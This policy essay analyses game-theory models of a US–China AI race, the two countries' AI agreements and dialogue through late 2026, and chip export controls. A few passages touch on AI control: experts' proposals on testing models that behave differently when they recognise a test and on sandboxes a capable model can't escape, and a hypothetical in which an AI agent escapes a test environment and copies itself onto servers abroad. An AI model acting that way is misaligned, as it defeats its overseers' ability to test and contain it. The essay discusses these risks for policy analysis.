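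*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) traces states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to their preferences. On that view, *k* depends on the situation rather than on a fixed national attitude, so it should be high for a model that a rival could quickly use in an attack and low for one that drafts hospital letters.

Grieco, Powell and Snidal answered one another in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's choice of assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell left out other reasons for states to care about gaps in gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that relative gains matter less as more states take part, even without the assumptions Grieco disputed. Grieco's view fits frontier AI better, because only two countries have leading developers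 and a new ability may have immediate military uses. Since many countries buy, adapt and use the models, Snidal's view is a better fit for adoption.

### How a race affects safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied a different choice: how much safety a team gives up in order to finish first. Their model works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, with every value equally likely.
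2. It chooses a safety level between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety.
3. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which also runs from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

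If both teams know that one is ahead by 0.3, the team behind can win only by accepting a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. At an enmity of 1, the team behind has nothing to lose by trying, so the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.6, and at an enmity of 0.3 or less it takes no risk.

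This is why more information about a rival can raise the danger. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting corners would make the difference between winning and losing. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take risks, and a weak team wins only when the others are weak too. If everyone knows everything, any close race becomes dangerous. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with a maximum capability of 2:

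| What teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 10% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 5% |

When there is little enmity between teams, the danger is greater if each knows only its own capabilities than if each knows everyone's, so the case for secrecy applies mainly to bitter rivals.

The argument for adoption implies lower enmity in the model. If the prize goes to whoever finishes first, coming second is a disaster in itself and enmity is close to 1. If most of the prize comes from using AI, a country that gets a comparable model seven months later still receives most of the benefit. Enmity might then be closer to 0.1, and with full information the risk falls from 42% to 5%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result for a pause on superintelligence.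 In its model, when the winner's advantage is smaller, a mutual pause becomes stable at a lower level of expected harm from losing control.

Being first to develop a capability could still be decisive in a cyberattack, so hostility might stay high even if civilian benefits spread widely. Countries that compete over adoption could also neglect safety when deploying AI in hospitals and power grids, rather than when developing it in laboratories.

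Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once, so no team can respond when a rival breaks a promise. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change speed at any time, and found that hidden progress makes restraint harder because a company that can conceal its work for longer can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The two results are compatible, since information can help rivals enforce restraint but is dangerous when they can use it only to judge how much to skimp on safety.

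Fudenberg and Koh also found that the level of danger affects which outcome is stable. Suppose racing would raise both companies' profits by 20% a year, and safety research can keep up with only half that pace. Slowing to the safe pace would reduce annual profit growth by about 10 percentage points, so both companies would be better off slowing down if racing carried a risk of disaster above roughly 10% a year. But this shared interest doesn't guarantee that they would slow down. Of racing and restraint, only racing is stable at low risk, both are stable at intermediate risk, much as in a stag hunt, and only restraint is stable at high risk. The model is about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

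### What could change the payoffs

Repetition can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the worked example with *k* at 0.6, suppose each country shares until the other races, and then races forever. A country that cheats gets 3 once and 0.8 in every later round, instead of 2 in every round. It gains nothing by cheating if it values the next round at least 45% as much as the present one. Regular testing rounds and the formal AI dialogue planned after the September 2026 talks could provide this repetition. Repetition won't sustain cooperation if one round could give the cheating country a permanent lead, or if *k* is 1 and there is nothing to preserve.

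Dividing an agreement into small steps reduces what a country can lose before it finds out that the other is cheating. If the two sides split the agreement in the example into ten equal parts, a country that ignored its rival's gains would lose 0.2 by sharing alone in one part, compared with 2 in the whole agreement. Jervis thought conflict would be much more common if international politics were not usually a series of small transactions. Inspection helps in a similar way, provided each side can check compliance. But small steps suit medical tests better than a shared base model, because a country can't take the model back once it has handed over a copy.

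Refusing to cooperate does less to hold back a rival that can sell to third countries. If Washington rejected a safe Chinese medical model, hospitals in India or Saudi Arabia could still buy it, so American patients would lose a useful product while China lost only part of its market. Liberman (1996) argued in *Trading with the Enemy* that unequal gains are less dangerous in a world of several powers, and predicted that worries about them would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War. American chip controls on China are strong evidence against that prediction. Babic and Wong expect medium-sized powers to gain bargaining strength by specialising and working together, but these countries are also markets that Washington and Beijing want to win.

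Domestic lobbies can change a government's payoffs even when its rival has not changed and everyone involved knows what the rival intends. Jervis noted that cooperation is especially difficult when a military-industrial complex gives a country reasons to value arms for their own sake. If contracts and political support made racing worth one more point whatever China did, the trust needed in the example at *k* = 0 would rise from 50% to 75%. If hospitals, exporters and software companies instead made sharing worth one more point, the trust needed would fall to 25%.

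### When governments do not know which game they are in

Governments have to estimate their own payoffs, and they can overlook a possible outcome. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about whether to extend a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covered what would happen if Britain built alone, Russia built alone or both built. It favoured building, but left out the possibility that neither would. Officials who are certain that the rival will race can make the same omission with AI.

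The two governments may also disagree about which game they are playing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that only Washington appears to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence. If American officials believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they will race, and Chinese officials who believe they are in a stag hunt will race too because they expect the Americans to. Roussel and colleagues add that states act on the danger they perceive, so two governments with the same evidence could reach different decisions about a pause.

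Even slight doubt about which game they are in can prevent two countries from cooperating. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models two countries with slightly different estimates of whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A country races if its estimate clearly points to a prisoner's dilemma. A country whose estimate is just good enough to consider sharing thinks there is about an even chance that the other's estimate is worse. If it needs better than even odds that the other will share, it races too. A country with a slightly better estimate expects this and also races, and the same reasoning repeats until no estimate is good enough. Both countries then race even when each is sure that the game is a stag hunt and that the other is sure of it too.

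Acharya and Ramsay also found that talking beforehand often fails to help, because a country that intends to race still benefits from persuading the other to share. Real officials rarely follow such a long chain of reasoning, so the result is a warning rather than a forecast. It also depends on the required level of trust being above 50%, as it is in the worked example for any *k* above 0.

An agreement can avoid that condition by protecting a country that shares when the other does not. With *k* at 0.2, if such a country received 1.5 instead of 0, the trust needed would fall from 69% to 35%, and cooperation would become possible again despite the doubt. A right to suspend recognition of the other side's tests as soon as a serious fault appears would offer some of that protection. A rule that each side hands over its data in stages, with the next part due only after the other has delivered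 its own, would also offer some.

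## What governments have agreed so far

None of the agreements that the United States and China had joined by early December 2026 requires either country to share anything, so none offers this kind of protection. Governments have mostly issued declarations and promised to keep talking. Their commitments concern wider use, which means helping people and businesses adopt AI; risk management, which means preventing or responding to harm; and limits on development, which would restrict what laboratories may build.

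| Text | Date | Main subject | Endorsed by both countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | Managing risk | Yes |
| UN resolution led by the United States | Mar 2024 | Wider use and managing risk | Yes |
| UN resolution led by China | Jul 2024 | Wider use | Yes |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons | Nov 2024 | Managing risk | Yes |
| Paris summit statement | Feb 2025 | Wider use and managing risk | China only |
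| China's Global AI Governance Action Plan | Jul 2025 | Wider use and managing risk | China only |
| APEC AI Initiative for 2026–30 | 2025 | Wider use | Yes |
| New Delhi summit declaration | Feb 2026 | Wider use | Yes |
| APEC ministers' Chengdu Statement | Jul 2026 | Wider use, with some attention to risk | Yes |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Sep 2026 | Mainly managing risk | Yes |
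| APEC leaders' Shenzhen texts | Nov 2026 | Wider use | Yes |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Nov 2026 | Managing risk | According to Trump |

None of the texts in the table limits AI development. The nuclear statement comes closest, but it restricts only one use of AI.

None of the texts is legally binding. UN General Assembly resolutions on subjects like this are recommendations, and summit declarations are statements of intent. In the *Shenzhen Outlook* (APEC, 2026), the leaders of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific, reaffirmed that it works by "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building principles". The promises between the US and China are political, so either government could drop them without breaking a treaty.

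### The two UN resolutions of 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024, without a vote. The United States led the drafting. Member states agreed to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and to narrow the gap between countries that have the technology and those that don't. They also called on one another to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law.

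China led the drafting of a second resolution, which the Assembly adopted in July. It concerns capacity-building, meaning the training, infrastructure and partnerships that developing countries need before they can use AI. Member states also favoured an open and non-discriminatory business environment, wording China can quote against American export controls.

The United States and China each co-sponsored the other's resolution. In doing so, both governments accepted that AI should be safe and should spread to countries that lack it, which is most of the common goal of a shared-adoption agreement. Agreement was easier because both resolutions leave out military uses and neither requires any particular country to pay for anything. The Indonesian hospitals from the earlier example could cite either resolution in a funding request, but no one would have to respond to the request.

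American policy has also changed since then. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

### Paris, New Delhi and China's own plan

At the first large AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a statement warning that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or accident. By the Paris summit of February 2025, the emphasis had moved to access, jobs, energy use and public trust.

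China was among about 60 countries that signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech there that too much regulation could kill a promising industry. Little in the statement would have constrained an American company, so the United States probably objected more to the statement's support for international governance than to any particular rule. The Trump administration did want other countries to adopt AI, though it preferred that they adopt American AI.

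China released its own plan, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published *Winning the Race*. The plan covers AI in industry, healthcare, education and farming, along with shared infrastructure, open-source software, common standards and help for developing countries. It also includes risk assessment and safety testing. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, at the same conference.

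A permanent organisation could have staff and a budget, which voluntary declarations lack. But Washington has good reason to be suspicious of a body that its rival proposed and would host. If the members were mainly countries that already buy Chinese technology, the organisation's work would be closer to export promotion or development aid than to shared adoption. The proposal is not binding, although a founding treaty could bind the countries that joined.

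More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026. It comes closer to shared adoption than any other summit text. It refers to a voluntary charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI, meaning wider access to the basic resources for building and using it. It also refers to a shared collection of successful uses that other countries can copy, and another of tools and tests for trustworthy AI. The collection of uses could do internationally what China's pilot bases are meant to do at home. Each government decides how much to contribute, if anything.

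### What APEC's members agreed before Shenzhen

APEC has produced the most detailed texts on AI adoption that both the United States and China have accepted. Its digital ministers drew attention to digital divides within and between economies in a statement (APEC, 2025), and its leaders adopted the AI Initiative for 2026–30 later that year. According to EconoTimes' *China's APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026), the initiative presents AI as a way to raise productivity. Its priorities include secure and accessible AI systems, workforce preparation, capacity-building and infrastructure investment.

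The ministers were more specific when they met in Chengdu in July 2026. In the *Chengdu Statement*, published by APEC (2026), they encouraged members to speed up "the responsible adoption of digital technologies and AI". The same emphasis appears in the title of a press release from that month, APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026). The ministers made several practical recommendations:

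- Small businesses should get affordable digital products that are easy to install.
- Schools and communities should teach people to use AI, and policymakers should learn about it too.
- Members should share AI-related knowledge and technologies voluntarily and "on mutually acceptable terms".
- Members should support open-source models and projects that have strong security.

These recommendations include two of the three parts of a shared-adoption agreement. The ministers stated a common goal and encouraged some sharing of the means to use AI, though any government can refuse to share by declining the terms. They didn't agree on the third part, common rules. The statement acknowledges members' "different approaches" to AI policy and encourages them only to exchange good practice on technical standards.

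The recommendation on open-source models could also support opposite policies. China could cite it to defend the spread of its open-weight models, while an American official could cite its security condition to keep them out. A common test would settle some of these disputes, but the ministers didn't propose one.

The ministers acknowledged the risks of data breaches, online scams and deliberate misuse of AI, but expressed "deep concern" only about scams, which were increasing across the region. These risks affect ordinary users and matter for adoption, because people who have lost money to a scammer using a fake voice may be slower to trust an AI service. The statement does not mention the risk of an AI system escaping human control.

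### What the leaders adopted in Shenzhen

APEC's leaders adopted two relevant texts at their meeting in Shenzhen on November 18 and 19. In the *Shenzhen Outlook*, they promised to support "the adoption of digital and emerging technologies across all sectors of the economy" to help people in every member economy. Taken literally, this commits the US and Chinese governments to supporting the use of AI in each other's factories. Each could also read it more narrowly, as a promise to support adoption at home. Neither reading would require either government to do anything new.

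The leaders adopted the other text, which is about jobs, on November 19, according to Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026). In the wording published by APEC (2026), they encouraged wider use of digital and emerging technologies, "where appropriate", in trade, energy, agriculture and other parts of the economy, and supported using them in education, transport and healthcare. They also promised to protect workers' rights and recommended retraining, help for small businesses, and technology that matches job seekers with vacancies.

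APEC's working group on human resources will lead follow-up on the jobs statement, and senior officials will cover progress in an annual report. But the leaders set no targets or deadlines, so a government could do nothing without breaking a promise. Because the human resources group is in charge, the reports will probably focus more on training than on how well AI products work.

The leaders avoided the term "AI". In the jobs statement, it appears only in the title of the AI Initiative. The English text of the *Shenzhen Outlook* warns of misuse of "digital and emerging technologies", but the Chinese version in 中国网's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026) refers to misuse of AI and other emerging technologies. The Chinese wording matches the ministers' English text from Chengdu, so negotiators may have changed the English late without changing the Chinese. They may have done so because an American executive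 order had replaced "AI" with "SI" in official use a month earlier, but this is a guess.

China had wanted a statement about AI itself. Days before the leaders met, EconoTimes described a Chinese proposal to encourage AI in healthcare, education and energy, with a call for safe and trusted development. The adopted jobs statement covers all three sectors but leaves out safe and trusted development. Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired APEC's senior officials, had told reporters that members had reached an important consensus on AI after discussing its "safe deployment and responsible application", according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). On these points, the *Shenzhen Outlook* contains only support for "responsible approaches" and a few lines about risk.

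"Digital and emerging technologies" includes AI, so the change of term doesn't reduce what the leaders encouraged. But it makes the text less useful as a basis for rules, because a rule about testing models or labelling their output has to be specific to AI. It couldn't apply to a payment terminal or a broadband cable.

Indonesia belongs to APEC, so these texts apply to the hospital network that downloaded a Chinese model. Both the United States and China have supported the use of new technology in healthcare, training for workers and voluntary sharing of AI knowledge. The hospitals could cite this support when asking their own government for money. But they still have no joint certificate for the model, no right to use either country's servers for computing and no promise of notice if a supplier withdraws a service.

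### Bilateral talks from Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

The most definite promise from that period came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was valuable to have on record, but it required little of either government because neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. They did not agree on a way to check each other's compliance.

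AI returned to the agenda at the Beijing summit of May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious flaws in the software of banks and other companies. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two delegations would set up a best-practices protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Both governments share that interest whatever they think of each other, since the same criminals could probably break into banks in either country.

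Bessent explained the American position to CNBC during the summit, saying it was of the utmost importance that the United States keep its lead and that he doubted there would be talks if China were ahead. He also wanted to build "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and then spread them around the world. If his view prevails, the talks will be about getting China to accept American rules. A shared-adoption agreement would need rules that both countries had written, and it would have to survive a change in which country leads.

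### The dialogue on risks and benefits

The two sides then held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, during the eighth round of those consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the talks in New York on the weekend of September 19 and 20. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25.

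During the visit, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026) and to hold the next round in November. They also agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents.

The word "benefits" allows officials to discuss AI adoption, which could include medical tests, weather forecasting or training for developing countries. But they have promised only to exchange views, which doesn't require either country to change its regulations.

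The trade channel has practical advantages for this subject. Its officials meet regularly, have direct access to both leaders and already negotiate product standards and market access. They could plausibly work out how an American regulator might accept a Chinese test of a scan reader. But either side could trade a concession on AI safety for one on soybeans, and if the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue could end too. The two governments would also have to bring in people who understand model testing or military systems.

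Most of the advice that American specialists gave before the November round was about safety. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported on a discussion at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, in early October. Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie specialist on China, suggested exchanges between technical experts on three problems:

- how to assess the risk of losing control of a model
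- how to test a model that may behave differently once it recognises a test
- how to build a closed test environment, or sandbox, that a capable model can't escape

Sheehan thought such exchanges could improve safety in both countries without binding limits on either. In the near term, he expected at best something short of cooperation but better than unrestrained competition. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was more cautious. He rejected arms control as a model for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate over them. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic subjects for negotiation.

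Lewis's advice suits shared adoption better than Sheehan's because a hospital or its regulator would use standards. Sheehan's topics are more urgent if models are becoming harder to contain. The two agendas need different experts, but the same dialogue could cover both.

### The incident channel

The incident channel began as an American proposal. On September 20, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparent". George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group thought other countries might follow the example.

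Suppose that an AI agent gets out of a test environment at an American company and starts copying itself onto rented servers in several countries, including China. Chinese engineers see an intrusion coming from American addresses and may suspect the American government. With a working channel, events could go like this:

1. The company reports the escape to an American agency.
2. Officials decide that it is serious enough to mention to China.
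3. They send their Chinese contact the time of the escape, the addresses the agent is using and a way to recognise it.
4. Chinese officials block the agent and reply with what they have found.

The September announcement didn't establish whether companies must report incidents, which incidents are serious enough, who answers in each capital or how soon. It also left open how much detail to share, which is especially difficult because a full account of how the agent broke into a server would show readers how to do it. The Chinese side would also have to decide whether to believe the warning, since a government that had launched a real attack could send the same one as cover. The two countries' earlier crisis lines have sometimes gone unanswered when they were needed.

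Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, proposed "selective sharing", in which each side would offer limited information about incidents that worry it, starting with cases that are already public. The two sides could share more over time instead of first negotiating a list of everything they must disclose. Starting small limits what either side can lose, but the channel would begin with the cases where a private warning is least useful, because everyone already knows about them.

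The convention that followed the Chernobyl accident is much firmer. It is a treaty that requires a state to report the time, place and nature of a nuclear accident that could affect other countries. A release of radiation is easier to define than an AI incident, and other countries can detect it, so a state gains little by hiding an accident. A government could more easily hide an AI failure, particularly one inside a secret programme.

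The scope of the channel will determine whether it helps adoption. Bessent's proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security, while the agreement Xinhua described covers "AI-related incidents" in general. An AI tool that missed cancers on scans in both countries would fit Xinhua's wording but probably not Bessent's. If the channel covers such failures, it could carry the error reports that mutual recognition of medical tests would require. Otherwise, regulators will need another way to warn each other.

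### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during the APEC summit. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and had a strong shared interest in it. He said "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," but that they "didn't get into the definition" of the minimum.

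The "minimum guardrails" in Trump's account of the conversation are not a commitment, because nobody could tell whether either country was keeping to them. The phrase could mean the incident channel that already exists on paper, the protocol against criminals and terrorists discussed in May, tests before a model's release, or something new. A shared interest in guardrails is also weaker than an agreement to build them. The leaders' talks on trade were more concrete, since officials were already choosing about $30 billion of goods on each side for lower tariffs, though they had not reached a final agreement.

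On the same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation that would control or suppress SI. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). In September, Xi had told Trump that their countries might compete but could cooperate even more, and had asked for joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI. In his speech to the other APEC leaders, he called for technology development to stay open, according to Associated Press' *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026).

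These positions differ more in tone than in substance. Trump objects to rules that would slow American companies, and he had already resisted calls to slow AI development because he thought a slowdown would help China catch up. Xi wants human control and international cooperation, but he has not publicly offered to limit what Chinese laboratories build. An incident channel or an exchange of testing methods would be compatible with both positions. Trump would find it much harder to accept a compulsory review before release, such as the one MacCarthy proposes. Xi's call for openness also serves China's interests, since three days earlier Washington had tightened limits on Chinese companies' access to American chips in overseas data centres.

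It is unclear whether officials held the round of talks due in November, and no results are known. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was not a substitute for it. The panel at Brookings had named two useful outcomes for the round, which were making the talks a regular, structured dialogue and setting up a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Chan considered both feasible, but Trump described neither in his remarks to NBC. ChinaTechNews reported in November that Bessent still expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models, so testing will probably be on the agenda whenever officials meet.

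### How much of the record concerns adoption

Wider use of AI is a main subject of eight of the 12 entries in the table, and the United States and China both endorsed six of those eight. It is not the main subject of any of the three entries that the two countries reached by themselves. In direct negotiations, the two governments discuss nuclear weapons, criminals, incidents and guardrails, and they refer to wider use only with the word "benefits".

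The Trump administration has been most willing to sign international texts on AI when they concern adoption. It refused to sign the Paris statement and rejects central control by international bodies, but it endorsed the New Delhi declaration and joined the consensus in Chengdu and Shenzhen. The texts it accepted promote the spread of AI and let governments decide how to do it. Common rules would therefore have a better chance in Washington if they were proposed as a way to sell and use AI safely rather than as regulation of the technology.

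But the two governments' willingness to sign is weak evidence that they share a goal. Both already wanted AI in their own hospitals and factories, so each could endorse adoption in general while hoping to stay ahead of the other. The wording they endorsed is also compatible with a race to adopt AI. A commitment that required a government to give something up would be better evidence, such as accepting one of the other country's test results, paying a stated sum for training in poorer countries or promising not to cut off certified medical models. Neither government had made such a commitment by early December.

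## Chip controls and the contest for export markets

Washington would give up little by accepting a medical test, but chips are a harder issue. Wide use of AI needs compute, and since 2022 the United States has restricted how much of it China can buy. American officials usually defend these export controls by citing frontier models and military systems, but a program that drafts discharge letters runs on the same chips. Anyone who proposes a shared-adoption agreement has to explain how Washington could want AI in Chinese hospitals while refusing to sell the chips it runs on.

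### How many chips a population needs

By a rough estimate from public figures, serving the 700 million people who use generative AI in China would take the equivalent of about 595,000 Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used roughly half its compute that year to serve about a billion people, which works out to about 850 chips for every million users.

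DeepSeek's figures point much lower. The company disclosed that on one day in February 2025 it served its V3 and R1 models with an average of about 1,814 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. They produced 168 billion tokens of answers, or about 93 million per chip. The number of chips a population needs is then:

chips = users × tokens per user per day ÷ tokens per chip per day

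| Use | Users | Tokens written per user per day | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, at DeepSeek's efficiency | 700 million | 5,000 | 38,000 |
| Chat, at OpenAI's ratio | 700 million | Unknown | 595,000 |
| Agents, with work spread over 24 hours | 100 million | 1 million | 1.1 million |
| Agents, all working the same eight hours | 100 million | 1 million | 3.2 million |

The token counts per user are assumptions. Five thousand tokens is about a dozen answers of 300 words each, and an agent writing 50 tokens a second produces a million in five and a half hours. The two chat estimates differ by a factor of 16, partly because OpenAI also serves images, long chains of reasoning and coding agents, and keeps spare capacity for busy hours.

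If the middle estimate of smuggling is right, China has around two million H100-equivalents, enough to give everyone a chatbot but not to give 100 million office workers, about one in seven of its workforce, an agent during a normal working day. Better software and chips will reduce the computing power needed per user, while larger models and longer tasks will increase it. Chinese laboratories also need these chips for research, so each new training run leaves fewer for users. Controls aimed at training therefore limit use as well, and increasingly so as people move from asking questions to delegating work.

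### From the 2022 controls to the H200 licences

The Biden administration's controls of October 2022 covered chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, which had slower links. A year later, the administration restricted chips by computing performance regardless of link speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's computing speed but slightly faster memory. The H20 was poor for training but good for inference, because a model reads its parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates text, so memory speed often limits how fast it runs.

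The H20 was the closest thing to a chip designed for using AI rather than training it, and the Trump administration banned its sale to China in April 2025. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay opposing the controls, explains that supporters saw inference as the last hardware choke point, since AI needs it to move from chatbots to reasoning systems and agents. Restricting inference chips can also limit training, because developers now train reasoning models by having them attempt a problem many times and rewarding the successful attempts. The administration reversed the ban that summer, but the episode makes it hard to argue that Washington has only tried to limit training.

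The Biden administration had meanwhile tried to control where chips went in the rest of the world. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, and would have imposed controls on the weights of some models. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The announcement left exporters unsure for 18 months which parts still applied.

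On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, put the policy into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would now review license applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The policy covers chips that score below 21,000 on the government's measure of total processing performance. The H100 and H200 both score about 15,800.

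The H200's advantage is its memory, which matters a great deal for serving large models. Z.ai has designed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a single copy would need the memory of 38 H100s or 22 H200s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security required Chinese buyers to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test each product's performance and security. Those conditions protected American technology but did not require any Chinese company to test its AI models for safety.

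Few of the chips had arrived by August. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that each company's American licence was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the Chinese mainland. Beijing was therefore also restricting China's compute, apparently to protect its own chipmakers. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products in the quarter to October 25 and then stopped shipping them. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, those sales would amount to about 80,000 chips, or 4% of China's stock. Nvidia's interim chief executive did not explain the halt.

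### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips abroad, and the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, targets that practice. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. This applies wherever the data centre is. Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future exports.

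"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance across linked sites, or about 760 H100s. Those chips would serve roughly 900,000 chatbot users at OpenAI's ratio and about 14 million at DeepSeek's efficiency. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, so the threshold could cover a serious training project, but it would also cover a moderately popular app that trains nothing. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what a person sees next on a shopping or video site, so officials can evidently make exceptions for civilian uses.

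The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing controls while "promoting the global adoption of American technology". It also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the AI talks with China.

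The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. If the Indonesian hospital network from the earlier example wants another rack of Nvidia servers, its supplier needs a licence. A qualifying American cloud company can install the same servers in Jakarta without one and rent them to the hospitals. Whether or not this is intended, the exemption encourages the hospitals to rent servers instead of owning them.

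### The chip bills in Congress

Congress was preparing to go further. By December 9, the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained three export-control measures, and lawmakers expected to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A year earlier, Nvidia had helped get a similar measure removed. This time, members of both parties were angry over questions about whether Nvidia had complied with export law. US prosecutors are looking into whether Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, helped smuggle chips to China, which Megaspeed denies.

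The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that exports would not reduce American supply or give unauthorised users remote access, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a summary from Senator Jim Banks' office. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* explains that the Chip Security Act would require mechanisms for detecting smuggled chips, and that the MATCH Act would make it harder for China to buy chipmaking machines from suppliers in other countries.

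Banks presents his bill as a way to reinforce Trump's policy, but it would also reduce Trump's control over that policy. Lawfare describes the dispute as partly about whether Congress or the president controls exports. If the ban became law in December 2026, no president could offer China top chips in exchange for concessions before mid-2028 without approval from Congress.

### The dispute over distillation

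A laboratory short of chips can save compute through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model when the competitor has forbidden it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a joint advisory in September, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, carried out "likely with Chinese government awareness".

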